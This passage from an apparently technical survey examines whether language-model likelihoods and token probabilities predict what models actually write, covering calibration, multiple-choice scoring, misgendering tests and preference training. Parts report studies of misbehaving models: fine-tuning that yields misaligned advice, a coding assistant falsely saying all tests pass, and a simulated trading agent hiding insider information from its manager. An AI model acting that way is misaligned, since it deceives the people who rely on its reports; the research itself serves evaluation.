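If a model reasons before answering, the right confidence depends on when the evaluator measures it. *CALIBER* (2026) trains models to give one estimate before reasoning and another afterwards, each with its own target. Suppose a model solves a problem in 12 of 20 attempts. Before reasoning, the right estimate is 0.6. After reasoning, the ideal estimate is 1 for each of the 12 correct answers and 0 for each of the 8 wrong ones.

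Reasoning can also have opposite effects on the calibration of token probabilities and of agreement between repeated samples. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tested models that handle both images and text, and found that reasoning worsened the calibration of a score based on token probabilities in most settings, in one case raising the ECE from 0.047 to 0.200. But it improved the calibration of agreement between samples in all 16 comparisons. The score based on token probabilities was the best calibrated of three measures in 13 of 16 settings without reasoning, while agreement between samples was best in 13 of 16 with reasoning. One reason may be that the probability of an answer after a reasoning trace depends on that particular trace, while repeated samples include many traces.

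This seems to conflict with Nakkiran and colleagues, who found that reasoning made agreement between samples a worse guide to the truth. But their pre-trained models were already well calibrated when they answered directly, whereas the post-trained Gemma3-4B-IT in *The Cost of Reasoning* started with an ECE of 0.521 for agreement on a visual mathematics test, which reasoning reduced to 0.268. Both results are compatible with reasoning leaving a moderate calibration error, however well calibrated the model was before.

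More reasoning can also raise confidence without making answers more accurate. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) looked at questions that models got wrong at every level of reasoning. Because all these answers are wrong, their ECE equals the average confidence. Going from low to high reasoning raised it by 7 percentage points for OpenAI's o3-mini and by 2 for Claude. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Flash predict how confident experts were in statements about climate science. Its predictions were 6% too confident without reasoning and 21.3% too confident with a budget of 384 tokens. The study compared confidence levels that the model wrote, not likelihoods, with the experts' judgment. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar effect in small models on problems designed to mislead them, but cautions that it may not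 generalize.

### Drawing from a stated distribution

Sometimes the user specifies the frequencies, as when Gu and colleagues requested lists in which 70% of the numbers were twos. The token probabilities matched each finished list on average, but at individual positions they followed one of two patterns, depending on the model. Models that Gu and colleagues call D-models ("deterministic") put nearly all the probability on one number at each position, while E-models ("exploratory") spread it more in line with the requested distribution. Qwen-2.5, Llama-3.1 and DeepSeek-V3 were D-models, and Mistral-Small, Gemma-2 and GPT-4o were E-models. The table gives the average difference per number in the 70% task.

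| Comparison | Qwen-2.5 (D-model) | Mistral-Small (E-model) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average token probabilities and the finished list | 0.005 | 0.018 |
| Token probabilities at each position and the request | 0.201 | 0.090 |
| Finished list and the request | 0.159 | 0.092 |

The probability a D-model assigns to "2" at one position in its list is usually near 0 or 1. This is a good forecast of the next number but gives little information about how many twos the whole list will contain. Gu and colleagues suspected that D-models raise the probability of numbers that are underrepresented so far, but the data did not support this, with correlations below 0.1. They now suspect that D-models follow some kind of overall plan.

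Neither type followed the request very well. On average, Qwen-2.5 did no better than a list of nothing but twos, which would differ from the requested distribution by 0.15 per number. The request in a task with a flatter distribution was for 20% fours and 10% each of the other eight digits from 1 to 9. The differences averaged 0.024 for D-models and 0.031 for E-models on that task. A list with equal numbers of all nine digits would be off by 0.020, and only DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o did better than this. Chance accounts for some of the error in lists of this length.

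These frequencies come from within single lists. Users more often want one choice at a time, and models do even worse at that. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) asked 11 models to draw from 15 distributions, either 1,000 times within one response or once in each of 1,000 separate requests. Within one response, the median model passed the statistical tests for 7% of the distributions. With separate requests, 10 of the 11 models passed none. The tests are strict, because in 1,000 draws an event with a 70% chance should occur between about 67% and 73% of the time. The gap between the two methods still makes sense, because a model can take earlier numbers into account in a long response, while in separate requests the variation has to come from the token probabilities. A model that puts nearly all of its probability on one value will keep returning that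 value.

An evaluator therefore cannot assume that a model will follow a rate just because its instructions contain one. Zhao and colleagues found that models failed to spread correct answers evenly across the answer positions when writing multiple-choice questions, and missed demographic targets when writing prompts for image generators.

*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) describes similar biases, such as a preference for the number 42, which probably appears often in training data. The strongest models did much better when they used a software tool or worked through the steps of a random-number algorithm in their reasoning. Both methods take a lot of computation if a model has to make many random choices. Using a tool can also fail if the model writes a program with a fixed starting value, or seed, because the program then produces the same number every time.

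*Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a prompt that instructs the model to write a random 16-character string first and base its choices on it. The string adds randomness, so the final number can vary even if each string leads almost certainly to one number. An evaluator would have to average over many strings to forecast how often a number appears. Wagner and Abend's approach is simpler for cases like this because the model states the distribution and ordinary software draws from it.

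## Do scored answer options match what the model writes?

Many tests of language models use likelihoods in place of written answers. The evaluator shows the model a question with options labelled A to D, looks up the probability of each letter as the next token, and counts the likeliest letter as the model's choice. Evaluators often rescale these probabilities so that they add up to 1, which gives each option i a share

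$$r_i = \frac{p(i \mid x)}{\sum_{j} p(j \mid x)},$$

where j runs over the listed options. If the options are short phrases without letters, the evaluator scores each phrase and picks the one with the highest log-likelihood, usually after dividing by its length.

The same format can measure tendencies such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or power-seeking, using questions that have no correct answer. In 2022, Perez and colleagues published large sets of such questions written by language models. One set, Anthropic's Advanced AI Risk dataset, has 24,500 multiple-choice questions in 16 categories, including "wealth seeking inclination" and "willingness to coordinate with other AIs". *Improving Model-Written Evals for AI Safety Benchmarking* reports various problems in datasets like this one and estimates that 45% of the AI safety benchmarks in one database contain model-written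 questions.

A model may pick a worrying option on such a test but not act that way when it writes freely, or the reverse. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* (2024) tested a method that adjusts a model's internal activations to make it more corrigible, meaning more willing to let people correct it or shut it down. The method worked on multiple-choice questions but failed when the model wrote open-ended responses. The prompts also differed, so this doesn't show that scoring options by likelihood caused the mismatch, but a developer who had looked only at the multiple-choice results would have misjudged how the model behaves in open-ended responses.

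### Probability outside the options

Rescaling always produces shares that add up to 1, even if the model would almost never write any of the options. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models a reading-comprehension question and a short note about the passage, and asked how many of 100 readers with only the note would answer correctly. The permitted answers were 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, but the prompt also included the original question's instruction to answer with A, B, C or D. In one case, Qwen3-4B put nearly all its probability for the first position on "A", and only about 5 × 10⁻¹² on the five numbers combined. With greedy decoding, it wrote "A" and then "50" on the next line. Rescaling the five numbers' probabilities at the first position would have produced a normal-looking forecast from options the model would almost never write there.

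Guo and colleagues call the total probability on the options' first tokens the option mass. They measured it on 64 questions with each of seven models. The median was below 0.5 for all seven and below 0.001 for six. On the three Qwen3 models in the main comparison, the rescaled forecasts ranked right and wrong answers no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.49. (AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher forecast than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance.)

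The quoted instruction was one of several causes. The chat templates for Mistral and Falcon left out a space before the reply, so the most likely next token was often just a space. For Phi-3, all five numbers began with the same token, so the first token did not distinguish them.

One fix is to write the start of the model's reply. When Guo and colleagues added "Out of 100 such readers, about ", the median option mass rose above 0.5 on all nine models they tried, and the average AUC of the three Qwen3 models rose to 0.62. But the forecasts' average squared error was 0.254, slightly worse than the 0.250 from answering 50% every time. The new probabilities also apply only to replies that begin with the added words, which the model might rarely write unprompted.

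The shares can be useful even when the option mass is low. The software package lm-polygraph estimates a model's confidence by asking the model whether its answer is true and reading the probability of "True". Its prompt labels the options (A) and (B), so on trivia questions the Qwen3 models nearly always started with a label instead. "True" and "False" together had a median probability of at most 5 × 10⁻⁸. The log-probability of "True" alone ranked right and wrong answers slightly worse than chance, at 0.47, but the share of "True" against "False" scored 0.86. The two probabilities evidently contained information about whether the answer was correct, but little about what the model would write, which was a label.

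### Competing wordings and unequal lengths

A letter stands for every wording of its option, so scoring letters largely removes the competition between wordings. Wordings still compete when the scored options are phrases. In an example from Holtzman and colleagues, someone wants to submerge himself in water, and the only sensible option is "whirlpool bath". A model may give most of its probability to "bathtub", which is not on the list, and so rank "puddle" above "whirlpool bath". They also describe GPT-3 choosing "USA" over "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but choosing "Canada" when the other option was written as "U.S. of A."

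*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* gives a formula for the total probability that the listed options lose to their synonyms:

$$\text{SFC} = \sum_{\ell \in L} \bigl[\, p(G_\ell \mid x) - p(\ell \mid x) \,\bigr],$$

where L is the list of options and $G_\ell$ contains every wording of option ℓ, including ℓ itself. If there are only a few wordings, the evaluator can add them up. *alkhder at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) does this for true-or-false questions by pooling "True", "true", "TRUE" and versions with a leading space, and likewise for "False".

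Phrases have too many synonyms for that, so Holtzman and colleagues divide by how likely the option is in general:

$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x_{\text{domain}})}.$$

If $x$ is "The bar closed because", then $x_{\text{domain}}$ is "because". A rare phrase gets a high score if $x$ makes it much more likely than $x_{\text{domain}}$ does. This often helps identify the correct option, but it makes the score a worse predictor of what the model writes. A model that nearly always writes "bathtub" will hardly ever write "whirlpool bath", however high that phrase scores.

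Plain log-likelihood also penalizes long options. Averaging the score over tokens removes that penalty but can favor long options whose later words are easy to predict. This table shows the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model that Holtzman and colleagues tested, under three scoring rules.

| Test | Log-likelihood | Log-likelihood per token | Ratio to generic opening |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |
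| CommonsenseQA | 61.0% | 57.4% | 66.7% |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |

The model is the same in every column, and no rule is best on all three tests. Of the three rankings, only the one by plain log-likelihood can match how often the model would write each option, and it has the lowest accuracy on OpenBookQA.

### Letters and written answers

Post-trained models often begin a reply with something other than an answer, which creates another source of mismatch. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, gave six chat models 414 survey questions about public issues, with the options in ten orders. They trained a classifier to identify the choice in each written reply, then compared it with the option letter the model gave the highest probability. For Llama2-7b, the two differed on as many as 66% of the questions. The rate fell to 13% for the largest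 Llama2 model.

Replies that began with "Sure!" explain some of the mismatch, since the letter probabilities at the first position describe replies the model was not going to give. Refusals explain more. Llama2-7b refused up to about half of the survey questions and every question in the "moral scenarios" part of the MMLU knowledge test. The letters still had probabilities, so an evaluator who ranked them would have recorded opinions the model declined to express. Telling the models to start with a letter reduced the mismatch for five of the six but did not eliminate it. Showing them a sample question that ended in "Answer: C" backfired. For Llama2-70b, "C" became the most likely letter on about 85% of the questions, while its written answers were spread more evenly.

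Letters and written answers can have similar overall accuracy even when they often disagree. On MMLU, Llama2-7b's letters and written answers differed on 51% of questions, but its accuracy was 35% by letter and 41% by written answer.

*Look at the Text*, a follow-up by Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), introduced typos, swapped words and reordered the options. When the letter chosen by first-token probability often disagreed with the written answer, the written answer was more stable. The exception was Mistral-7b, which usually started with a letter and had a mismatch rate of only 10%. Gemma-7b had the highest mismatch rate, at 57%, and its MMLU accuracy was 30% by first token and 51% by text. Gemma usually began by repeating "Answer:", but reading its third token instead helped only a little. These rates are out of date, since the models are from 2023 and early 2024, but the same problem can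 affect any model that doesn't begin with its answer.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of extracting answers with the judgments of human annotators. The annotators read 1,000 responses from eight models with up to 8 billion weights and noted the option chosen in each. The table shows each method's agreement with the annotators as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and is 100 for perfect agreement.

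| Method | No format instruction | Fixed answer format |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Letter probabilities after "Answer:" | 74.7 | 94.1 |
| Text-matching rules | 90.7 | 97.9 |
| Language model trained to extract answers (xFinder-Llama) | 95.8 | 98.4 |
| Another human | 98.2 | 98.7 |

A strict format therefore removes most of the mismatch between the likelihoods and the written answers, but it can also change those answers. On a corrected version of MMLU, average accuracy, based on the answers the extraction models identified in the text, was 59.7% without a format instruction and 58.0% with one. For forecasting behavior, the bigger limitation is that good agreement under a strict format is evidence only about replies to prompts that demand that format.

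Likelihoods do better at tracking a skill over many questions. In *From Understanding to Generation*, Hangya, Küch and Gold (2025) turned tests that require written answers into multiple-choice ones and ran both versions on eight pre-trained models at different points in training. On trivia questions, the two accuracies had an average correlation of 0.87 over the course of training. Scoring only the correct answer, without comparing it to wrong ones, worked much worse. For trivia the correlation was −0.58, though with so few checkpoints this could be chance. These results favor ranking answer options as a way to monitor training that takes little compute. However, the models had no post-training, so they hadn't learned to open with phrases like "Sure!", and a high correlation between averages is weak evidence about any one answer.

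Likelihood-based scores can also be less noisy. In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025) told Llama 3.1 8B that it was a person of a certain sex, ethnicity or migration status, then gave it MMLU questions. Its accuracy varied less across these personas when they scored the likelihood of each answer option (average standard deviation 0.013) than when they scored the generated answer (0.020). They attribute the difference to noise in generation. But if some of the extra variation is a real effect of the persona, likelihood scores would miss differences that users see in generated answers.

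### Misgendering, measured both ways

*Agree to Disagree?* (Subramonian, Gautam et al., 2025) most directly compares scored options with generated text for a harmful behavior, measuring how often models use the wrong pronoun for a person. Some existing tests used likelihoods and others used generated text. Subramonian and colleagues converted three datasets so that each could be used both ways, then tested six models from the Llama, OLMo and Mixtral families on the pronouns "he", "she", "they" and "xe".

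Two of the datasets, MISGENDERED and RUFF, consist of short passages with a missing pronoun. One example gives Reise's pronouns as xe/xem/xyrs, adds that Reise was very stoic, and continues "___ rarely showed any emotion." The likelihood test fills the gap with each pronoun and checks whether the correct one makes the whole passage most likely. For the generation test, the researchers cut the passage off before the gap and let the model continue. In another version, they kept the whole passage, with the correct pronoun filled in.

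The third dataset, TANGO, already had openings for models to continue. The researchers shortened each continuation so that it contained only one pronoun, rewrote it with each of the four pronouns and scored the four versions. In all the generation tests, they used a simple rule that treated the first pronoun in the text as the model's choice and counted text without pronouns as correct.

The two methods gave conflicting verdicts on 20.2% of instances, and on 24.2% when the person's pronoun was "xe". Much of the roughly 80% agreement could be chance, because most verdicts were "correct". If a model passed the likelihood test on 90% of instances and the generation test on 88%, and the two results were unrelated, they would still match about 80% of the time (0.90 × 0.88 + 0.10 × 0.12). Subramonian and colleagues therefore also report a correlation coefficient, which is zero in such a case. On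 MISGENDERED, it ranged from −0.05 to 0.18 when the models continued from before the gap, and most values were statistically indistinguishable from zero. It was also low on RUFF, with a maximum of 0.24, but ranged from 0.40 to 0.76 on TANGO.

They also derive how often disagreement should occur even if the likelihoods are exactly right. Let b be the text before the gap, a the text after it, and C the set of pronouns that fit the grammar. The likelihood test chooses

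$$c^* = \arg\max_{c \in C}\; p(c \mid b)\, p(a \mid b, c).$$

If the model continues from b and its first token is one of these pronouns, the probability that it writes a different one is

$$\delta = 1 - \frac{p(c^* \mid b)}{\sum_{c \in C} p(c \mid b)}.$$

Suppose that after "Reise was very stoic." the model gives "Xe" a probability of 0.30, "He" 0.15, "They" 0.10 and "She" 0.05, and the rest of the sentence is equally likely after each. The likelihood test picks "Xe" and records a pass. But δ is 1 − 0.30/0.60, or 0.5, so half the continuations that start with a pronoun will misgender Reise. The likelihoods are correct in this example, but the evaluator kept only the most likely pronoun when they could have reported the 0.5.

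The text after the gap can increase the mismatch. If "rarely showed any emotion" were three times as likely after "He" as after the other pronouns, the test would pick "He", and δ would be 0.75. This δ overstates how often the verdicts would conflict, because "He" and "They" would both count as misgendering. Only "Xe" would produce a conflicting verdict, with a probability of 0.5. The formula also assumes ordinary sampling, whereas the experiments used top-p 0.95 and kept only the 50 most likely tokens.

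Subramonian and colleagues suggest that models are unlikely to write the sentences in MISGENDERED and RUFF, which would explain why TANGO did better. TANGO's sentences came from the models themselves. But this also gave its likelihood test an advantage, because the model had written the words after each pronoun to follow that pronoun. The researchers note that the two measurements are not independent.

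The generation test also made errors. Two of the researchers annotated 2,400 continuations and found that the rule missed wrong pronouns later in the text and sometimes counted pronouns that referred to someone else. Models often avoided pronouns by repeating the person's name. Some misgendered people in other ways that a likelihood test comparing only pronouns can't detect, such as calling Elizabeth, whose pronouns were he/him, "a girl".

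### Does the model think Harry Potter is real?

Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, compared likelihoods with sampling in order to measure what models believe. They trained models on invented documents to give them chosen beliefs, for instance that a fictitious AI company exists. As a side effect, the models began to treat other invented things as real. To measure this, the researchers asked questions such as whether Tavoxidine, a made-up name, is real or fictional, and started the reply with "It is". The belief score was the share of "real":

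$$\text{belief} = \frac{p(\text{real})}{p(\text{real}) + p(\text{fictional})}.$$

They call the denominator, which is the total probability of the two scored answers, the anchor mass. It is much like Guo and colleagues' option mass. Before this training, the median anchor mass was below 0.05 for four of the seven question wordings on Qwen3-14B and for five of the seven on Llama-3.3-70B. With those wordings, most replies would therefore have continued with some other word.

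Nutter and colleagues checked whether this distorted the scores by sampling eight replies at temperature 0.8 for every combination of entity, question wording and system prompt. They used 125 entities, and a judge model decided whether each reply treated the entity as real. The table gives the average belief that an entity is real for models trained directly on the invented documents, excluding replies the judge could not classify.

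| Kind of entity | Qwen, likelihood | Qwen, sampled | Llama, likelihood | Llama, sampled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real, such as Marie Curie | 91.5% | 98.5% | 92.8% | 98.4% |
| Famous fiction, such as Harry Potter | 52.8% | 30.3% | 44.8% | 17.6% |
| Made up for the test | 60.1% | 58.2% | 71.3% | 65.0% |

The likelihoods overstated belief in famous fictional entities by 22 percentage points for Qwen and 27 for Llama, and slightly understated belief in real ones. The lower temperature may explain some of this, but the scores also left out most of the replies the models could give.

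Even so, the likelihoods ranked the 72 combinations of model, training method, training stage and kind of entity well, with a correlation of 0.974 between the two measures. Nutter and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a gentler training method caused less of the side effect. Both measures showed that it did, except after one type of further training, where the two training methods barely differed. But an evaluator who used the same likelihoods to estimate how often a model would call Harry Potter real would have been badly wrong.

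Sampling also has a weakness here, because the judge can't classify every reply. For made-up entities, it could classify only 32% of the replies from the directly trained Llama models, compared with 71% from those trained with the gentler method. The difference between the methods ranged from 25 to 60 percentage points, depending on how the researchers counted the unclassified replies, and was 44 points when measured by likelihoods.

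### Checks an evaluator can run

The cheapest check is to report the probability mass that the options cover. Let μ be that mass and r the share of one option. The model begins its reply with that option with probability μr, and the remaining 1 − μ could all express the same answer in other words, or none of it could. The true frequency of the answer is therefore between

$$\mu r \quad\text{and}\quad \mu r + (1 - \mu).$$

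With a share of 0.9 and a mass of 0.98, the range is 0.882 to 0.902. With the same share and a mass of 0.05, it is 0.045 to 0.995, which is too wide to be of much use to the evaluator. These limits assume that a reply starting with an option's token gives that answer. Guo and colleagues mention that a reply starting with "A" may instead be "A clever question!", which doesn't choose option A.

They also recommend looking at the most likely token at the scored position and reading what the model writes from there. This reveals openings like "Sure!", refusals, missing spaces and answers to the wrong question. The evaluator should confirm that the options start with different tokens in the actual prompt, since tokenizing each option separately can give a different result. If starting the reply for the model raises the total probability of the options, the evaluator should repeat all these checks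 with the new opening.

An evaluator can add up the probabilities of an option's different spellings, and can shuffle the order of lettered options and average the results. Even after these corrections, the evaluator needs to sample ordinary replies to find out whether the scores match behavior, comparing how often the model gives each answer with the frequency the scores predict. The prompts and decoding settings should preferably be the ones users will have. Subramonian and colleagues recommend using generated text from the start if the model's job is to generate text.

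## Does a higher likelihood for a bad response mean more misbehavior?

Lying to a user or giving reckless advice usually takes whole sentences, so answer letters and single words can't cover it. An evaluator can instead use the likelihood margin between a bad response b and a good response g to the same prompt x:

$$M(x) = \log p(b \mid x) - \log p(g \mid x).$$

Some researchers first divide each log-likelihood by the number of tokens to get a per-token margin. In experiments so far, models have often but not always behaved worse as the margin rose, and the size of the margin has poorly predicted how often a model misbehaves.

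### Why researchers use margins

Nadaf preferred margins to judged samples because margins are differentiable and the judge's scores were coarse. A coherent response counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment. The judge gave either a 20 or a 30 to more than four fifths of 2,100 responses from one fine-tuned model, so the misalignment rate depended mostly on which of the two it gave.

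Nadaf calculated how the first training step would move the margin. Across 75 groups of prompts, this predicted movement correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with the actual movement during up to 375 steps of training, mostly because some prompts have margins that move easily whatever the training data. But the calculation wrongly predicted which models would give more misaligned responses. Models trained on insecure code gave them 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for models trained on the same code presented as teaching material.

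### Margins near zero, misbehavior near half

Haseeb and Tahir measured both margins and sampled behavior on the same nine prompts. They trained three copies of a small Qwen model on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless recommendations about extreme sports. For each prompt, they scored one misaligned and one aligned response and sampled 16 new responses from each model. The last column of the table shows the rate each margin would imply for a single prompt if both responses were 200 tokens long and equally typical of their kind.

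| Training data | Mean per-token margin | Misaligned samples | Rate implied by the margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical advice | −0.009 | 38.9% | 14% |
| Financial advice | 0.013 | 50.7% | 93% |
| Extreme sports | −0.022 | 41.7% | 1% |

The implied rates are far apart because small gaps per token add up over a long response. A gap of −0.022 nats per token totals −4.4 nats over 200 tokens, which makes the bad response about 80 times less likely than the good one. Yet the sports model misbehaved in 42% of samples. Decoding settings can't explain this, since Haseeb and Tahir sampled at temperature 1 without removing any tokens.

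The explanation is that each pair covers only two wordings. Let B be the set of all bad responses and G the set of all good ones. Let $s_b$ be the share of B's probability that belongs to the scored bad response, and $s_g$ the equivalent share for the good one. Then

$$\log \frac{p(B \mid x)}{p(G \mid x)} = M(x) + \log \frac{s_g}{s_b}.$$

The left side is the log odds of bad behavior, which the evaluator wants to know. The margin equals these log odds only if each of the two scored responses has the same share of its group's probability. For the coding assistant, "Yes, all tests pass." had 37% of the probability of the listed false responses, and "No, I did not run them." had 83% of that of the true ones. The correction is therefore log(0.83/0.37), or about 0.8. Adding it to the margin of −0.23, which favors the honest response, gives log odds of about 0.56 in favor of a false response.

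With responses of several hundred tokens, both shares are tiny and nobody knows their ratio. On individual prompts, the medical model's per-token margins ranged from −0.33 to 0.62. Over 200 tokens, a margin of 0.62 adds up to 124 nats, or a factor of about $10^{54}$. These margins probably mostly reflect how natural each wording is, since taken literally they would mean that the model always misbehaves on one prompt and never on another.

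The way Haseeb and Tahir made their pairs also pushes the averages toward zero. The medical model wrote both responses in every pair, and text that a model writes tends to have a similar log-likelihood per token whether its content is good or bad. Even raising the rate of misbehavior from 1% to 99% makes little difference to a per-token average, because it changes the log odds by 9.2 nats, or 0.046 per token over 200 tokens.

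Dividing by length can reverse the comparison. Suppose a bad response has 120 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.50, and a good one has 100 tokens with an average of −0.52. The bad response scores 0.02 higher per token, but its total log-likelihood is −60 and the good response's is −52, so the model would write the good response about 3,000 times as often.

Changes in the margin were more informative. Training raised the margin above the original model's on at least 49 of 50 other prompts for each of the three models, by 0.41 to 0.47 per token on average. Haseeb and Tahir also replaced the output of a few attention heads, the parts of the network that move information between token positions, with that of the original model. Replacing three heads lowered the margins of the medical, financial and sports models by 0.057, 0.120 and 0.100. Replacing five heads, including those three,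 lowered their misalignment rates by 16, 38 and 31 percentage points, which ranks the models in the same order. This agreement is only suggestive, since three models would rank the same way by chance one time in six. But the formula gives a reason to expect it, because the unknown correction cancels out if the wording shares stay about the same when the model changes.

### When good and bad responses both become more likely

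The shares do not always stay the same. In another experiment, Nadaf trained models on bad advice from different fields, and one model on the same total amount of harmless text. The harmless text consisted of secure code, good medical advice and two sets of technical questions and answers. The table shows how much training raised the log-likelihoods (in nats) of fixed bad and good responses, and how often the judge rated new responses misaligned.

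| Training data | Rise for bad responses | Rise for good responses | Rise in margin | Misaligned samples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless, four fields | 115 | 77 | 38 | 1.0% |
| Bad code and medicine | 124 | 83 | 41 | 17.6% |
| Bad advice in all four fields | 128 | 84 | 44 | 26.9% |
| Bad finance and sports | 122 | 77 | 45 | 24.5% |
| Bad code and finance | 124 | 74 | 50 | 41.0% |

Training on harmless data raised the log-likelihood of the bad responses by 115 nats, but the model almost never wrote anything misaligned. So about 90% of the rise from training on bad data in all four fields was not due to the data being bad. Nadaf did not find out why the good responses also became more likely. Perhaps any training of this kind makes the model better at predicting text in the style of the fixed responses.

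The margin puts nine of the ten pairs of models in the table in the right order. This is encouraging, although the rates come from only 52 prompts and most of the differences among the models trained on bad data could be chance. Training on insecure code alone breaks the pattern. It raised the margin by 40 to 46 nats, depending on the amount of training data, more than the harmless data did and about as much as most of the mixtures did, but only 1.8% of that model's responses were misaligned.

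A rise in likelihood can also come from a model becoming less certain in general. In *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, Giordani (2025) measured the probability that three versions of a Qwen coding model assigned to one harmful reply, in which an assistant wishes it could kill people who are dangerous to it. The pre-trained version and the version trained on insecure code both assigned the reply a much higher probability than the post-trained assistant did. Giordani argues that training on insecure code wears away the assistant's earlier safety training instead of teaching it anything new, and reports the same pattern on larger datasets.

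But the same two versions also spread their probability over more words. After "I wish I could", the assistant put most of its probability on a few words such as "help", while the other two had flatter distributions that included "control" and "erase". A flatter distribution gives more probability to nearly all unlikely text, including harmless text. The comparison therefore fits Giordani's account, but it would also fit a model that had simply become less predictable. Scoring unlikely harmless replies alongside the harmful one would help distinguish these two explanations.

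### A favored truth and a sampled lie

As with the pronoun tests, an evaluator who knows which answer is more likely still can't be sure which one the model will write. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) gave two models a 20-line equipment log and asked yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it recorded more than five warnings. Sampling sometimes produced the false answer even though the model assigned the true one a higher probability.

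The decoding settings made it impossible to sample the false answer in most cases. It remained possible in 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen, and in those cases about one sampled answer in five was false. Averaged over all 480 cases, roughly 5% of sampled answers were false for Gemma and 1% for Qwen.

Shkolnikov is concerned with what a false answer reveals about the model. If the model gave the true answer a higher probability and a random draw happened to pick the false one, the false answer is poor evidence that the model was trying to deceive anyone, so there is good reason to check the probabilities before attributing a motive. A forecast should still count such answers, because the user receives a false answer either way.

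Shkolnikov also used likelihoods to study a simulated stock trader that had acted on inside information. Gemma assigned a share of probability to answers concealing the tip that was 33 percentage points higher when the manager did not already know about it than when the manager did, and Qwen's share was 13 points higher. These differences depended heavily on how the question was phrased, at 59 and 25 points with positive phrasing but only 8 points and 1 point with negative phrasing. Shkolnikov interprets only the differences between conditions, not the shares themselves. Even those differences would poorly predict how often a trading agent would lie in its own reports.

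### Ranking accuracy and win rate

Developers have the same problem when they train models on human preferences. In direct preference optimization (DPO), let g be the response that people preferred in a pair and b the other one. If $M_{\text{ref}}$ is the margin before training and M the margin now, the loss that training minimizes is

$$-\log \sigma\bigl(\beta\,[M_{\text{ref}}(x) - M(x)]\bigr), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}},$$

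where β is a constant that the developer chooses. The loss depends only on how far the margin has moved, so it can fall a long way while the worse response stays more likely. Suppose β is 0.1 and the model starts with a margin of 50 nats in favor of the worse response. Cutting the margin to 25 nats lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.08, but the ranking is still wrong. It becomes right only when the loss reaches 0.007.

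Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, found that this happens in practice. They measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model gives the preferred response at least as high a likelihood as the other. Most of the preference-trained models they tested scored below 60% on common datasets. On one dataset, four chat models scored 40% to 42% when responses were compared by total likelihood, and 53% to 54% when compared by likelihood per token. The total-likelihood scores are below chance, probably because people tend to prefer longer responses, which have lower total likelihoods. When Chen and colleagues trained models with DPO themselves, fewer than 10% of the pairs that started in the wrong order had switched by the time the models began to overfit.

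Ranking accuracy is measured on fixed responses. Researchers usually evaluate the responses a model writes by its win rate, which is how often people or a judge model prefer them to a competitor's. Chen and colleagues tracked both measures while training a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights with DPO, using GPT-4 to judge its responses to 500 prompts. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together at first, but as the weights moved further from their starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. The loss on held-out pairs was also still improving, so an evaluator who looked only at fixed responses would have missed the drop in win rate.

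The advice to look at changes in a margin is therefore most reliable when the model is still close to the one the evaluator started from. How close it must be is unclear, because the comparison used one small model and one dataset.

In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) give a mathematical reason for the mismatch. They set two requirements for any score based on preferences. First, when there is only one prompt and each model always gives the same response, the score must rise with the probability that people prefer the model's response. Second, if a developer answers some requests with one model and the rest with another, the overall score must be the average of the two models' scores, weighted by the fraction of requests each model answers. They prove that only a win rate, or a version of it that rescales the preference probabilities, meets both requirements.

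If two models each handle half the requests, a measure of the combined system's behavior should equal the average of the two models' scores. Ranking accuracy fails this test. Suppose one model gives a good response a probability of 0.010 and a bad one 0.001, while another gives them 0.001 and 0.002. Their ranking accuracies on this pair are 100% and 0%, which average to 50%. But the combined system gives the responses probabilities of 0.0055 and 0.0015, so its ranking accuracy is 100%. A behavior probability passes the test, because the combined system's rate of bad responses is exactly the average of the two models' rates.

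### Training that makes both responses less likely

DPO can improve the margin between a good response and a bad one while making the good response less likely, as long as the bad one's likelihood falls more. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement. Probabilities must add up to 1, so the probability that both responses lose goes to other responses, which the evaluator is not scoring.

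To find out where the preferred answer's lost probability goes, researchers trained models on a single prompt that asked whether the model agreed with a statement, with one-token answers. The table shows the largest drop in the preferred answer's probability during training, averaged over ten runs, and some of the tokens that became more likely. In some cases, other spellings of the preferred answer also became more likely.

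| Model | Trained to prefer | Probability of preferred answer | Tokens with a different meaning that gained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 to 0.01 | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 to 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 to 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

Razin and colleagues trace this to how the network represents the two answers. A training step moves the network's internal state in the direction that separates the preferred answer from the other. "No" and "Never" have similar representations, so the difference between them contains little of the negative meaning they share. Another token, even "Yes", can lie further in that direction than "No".

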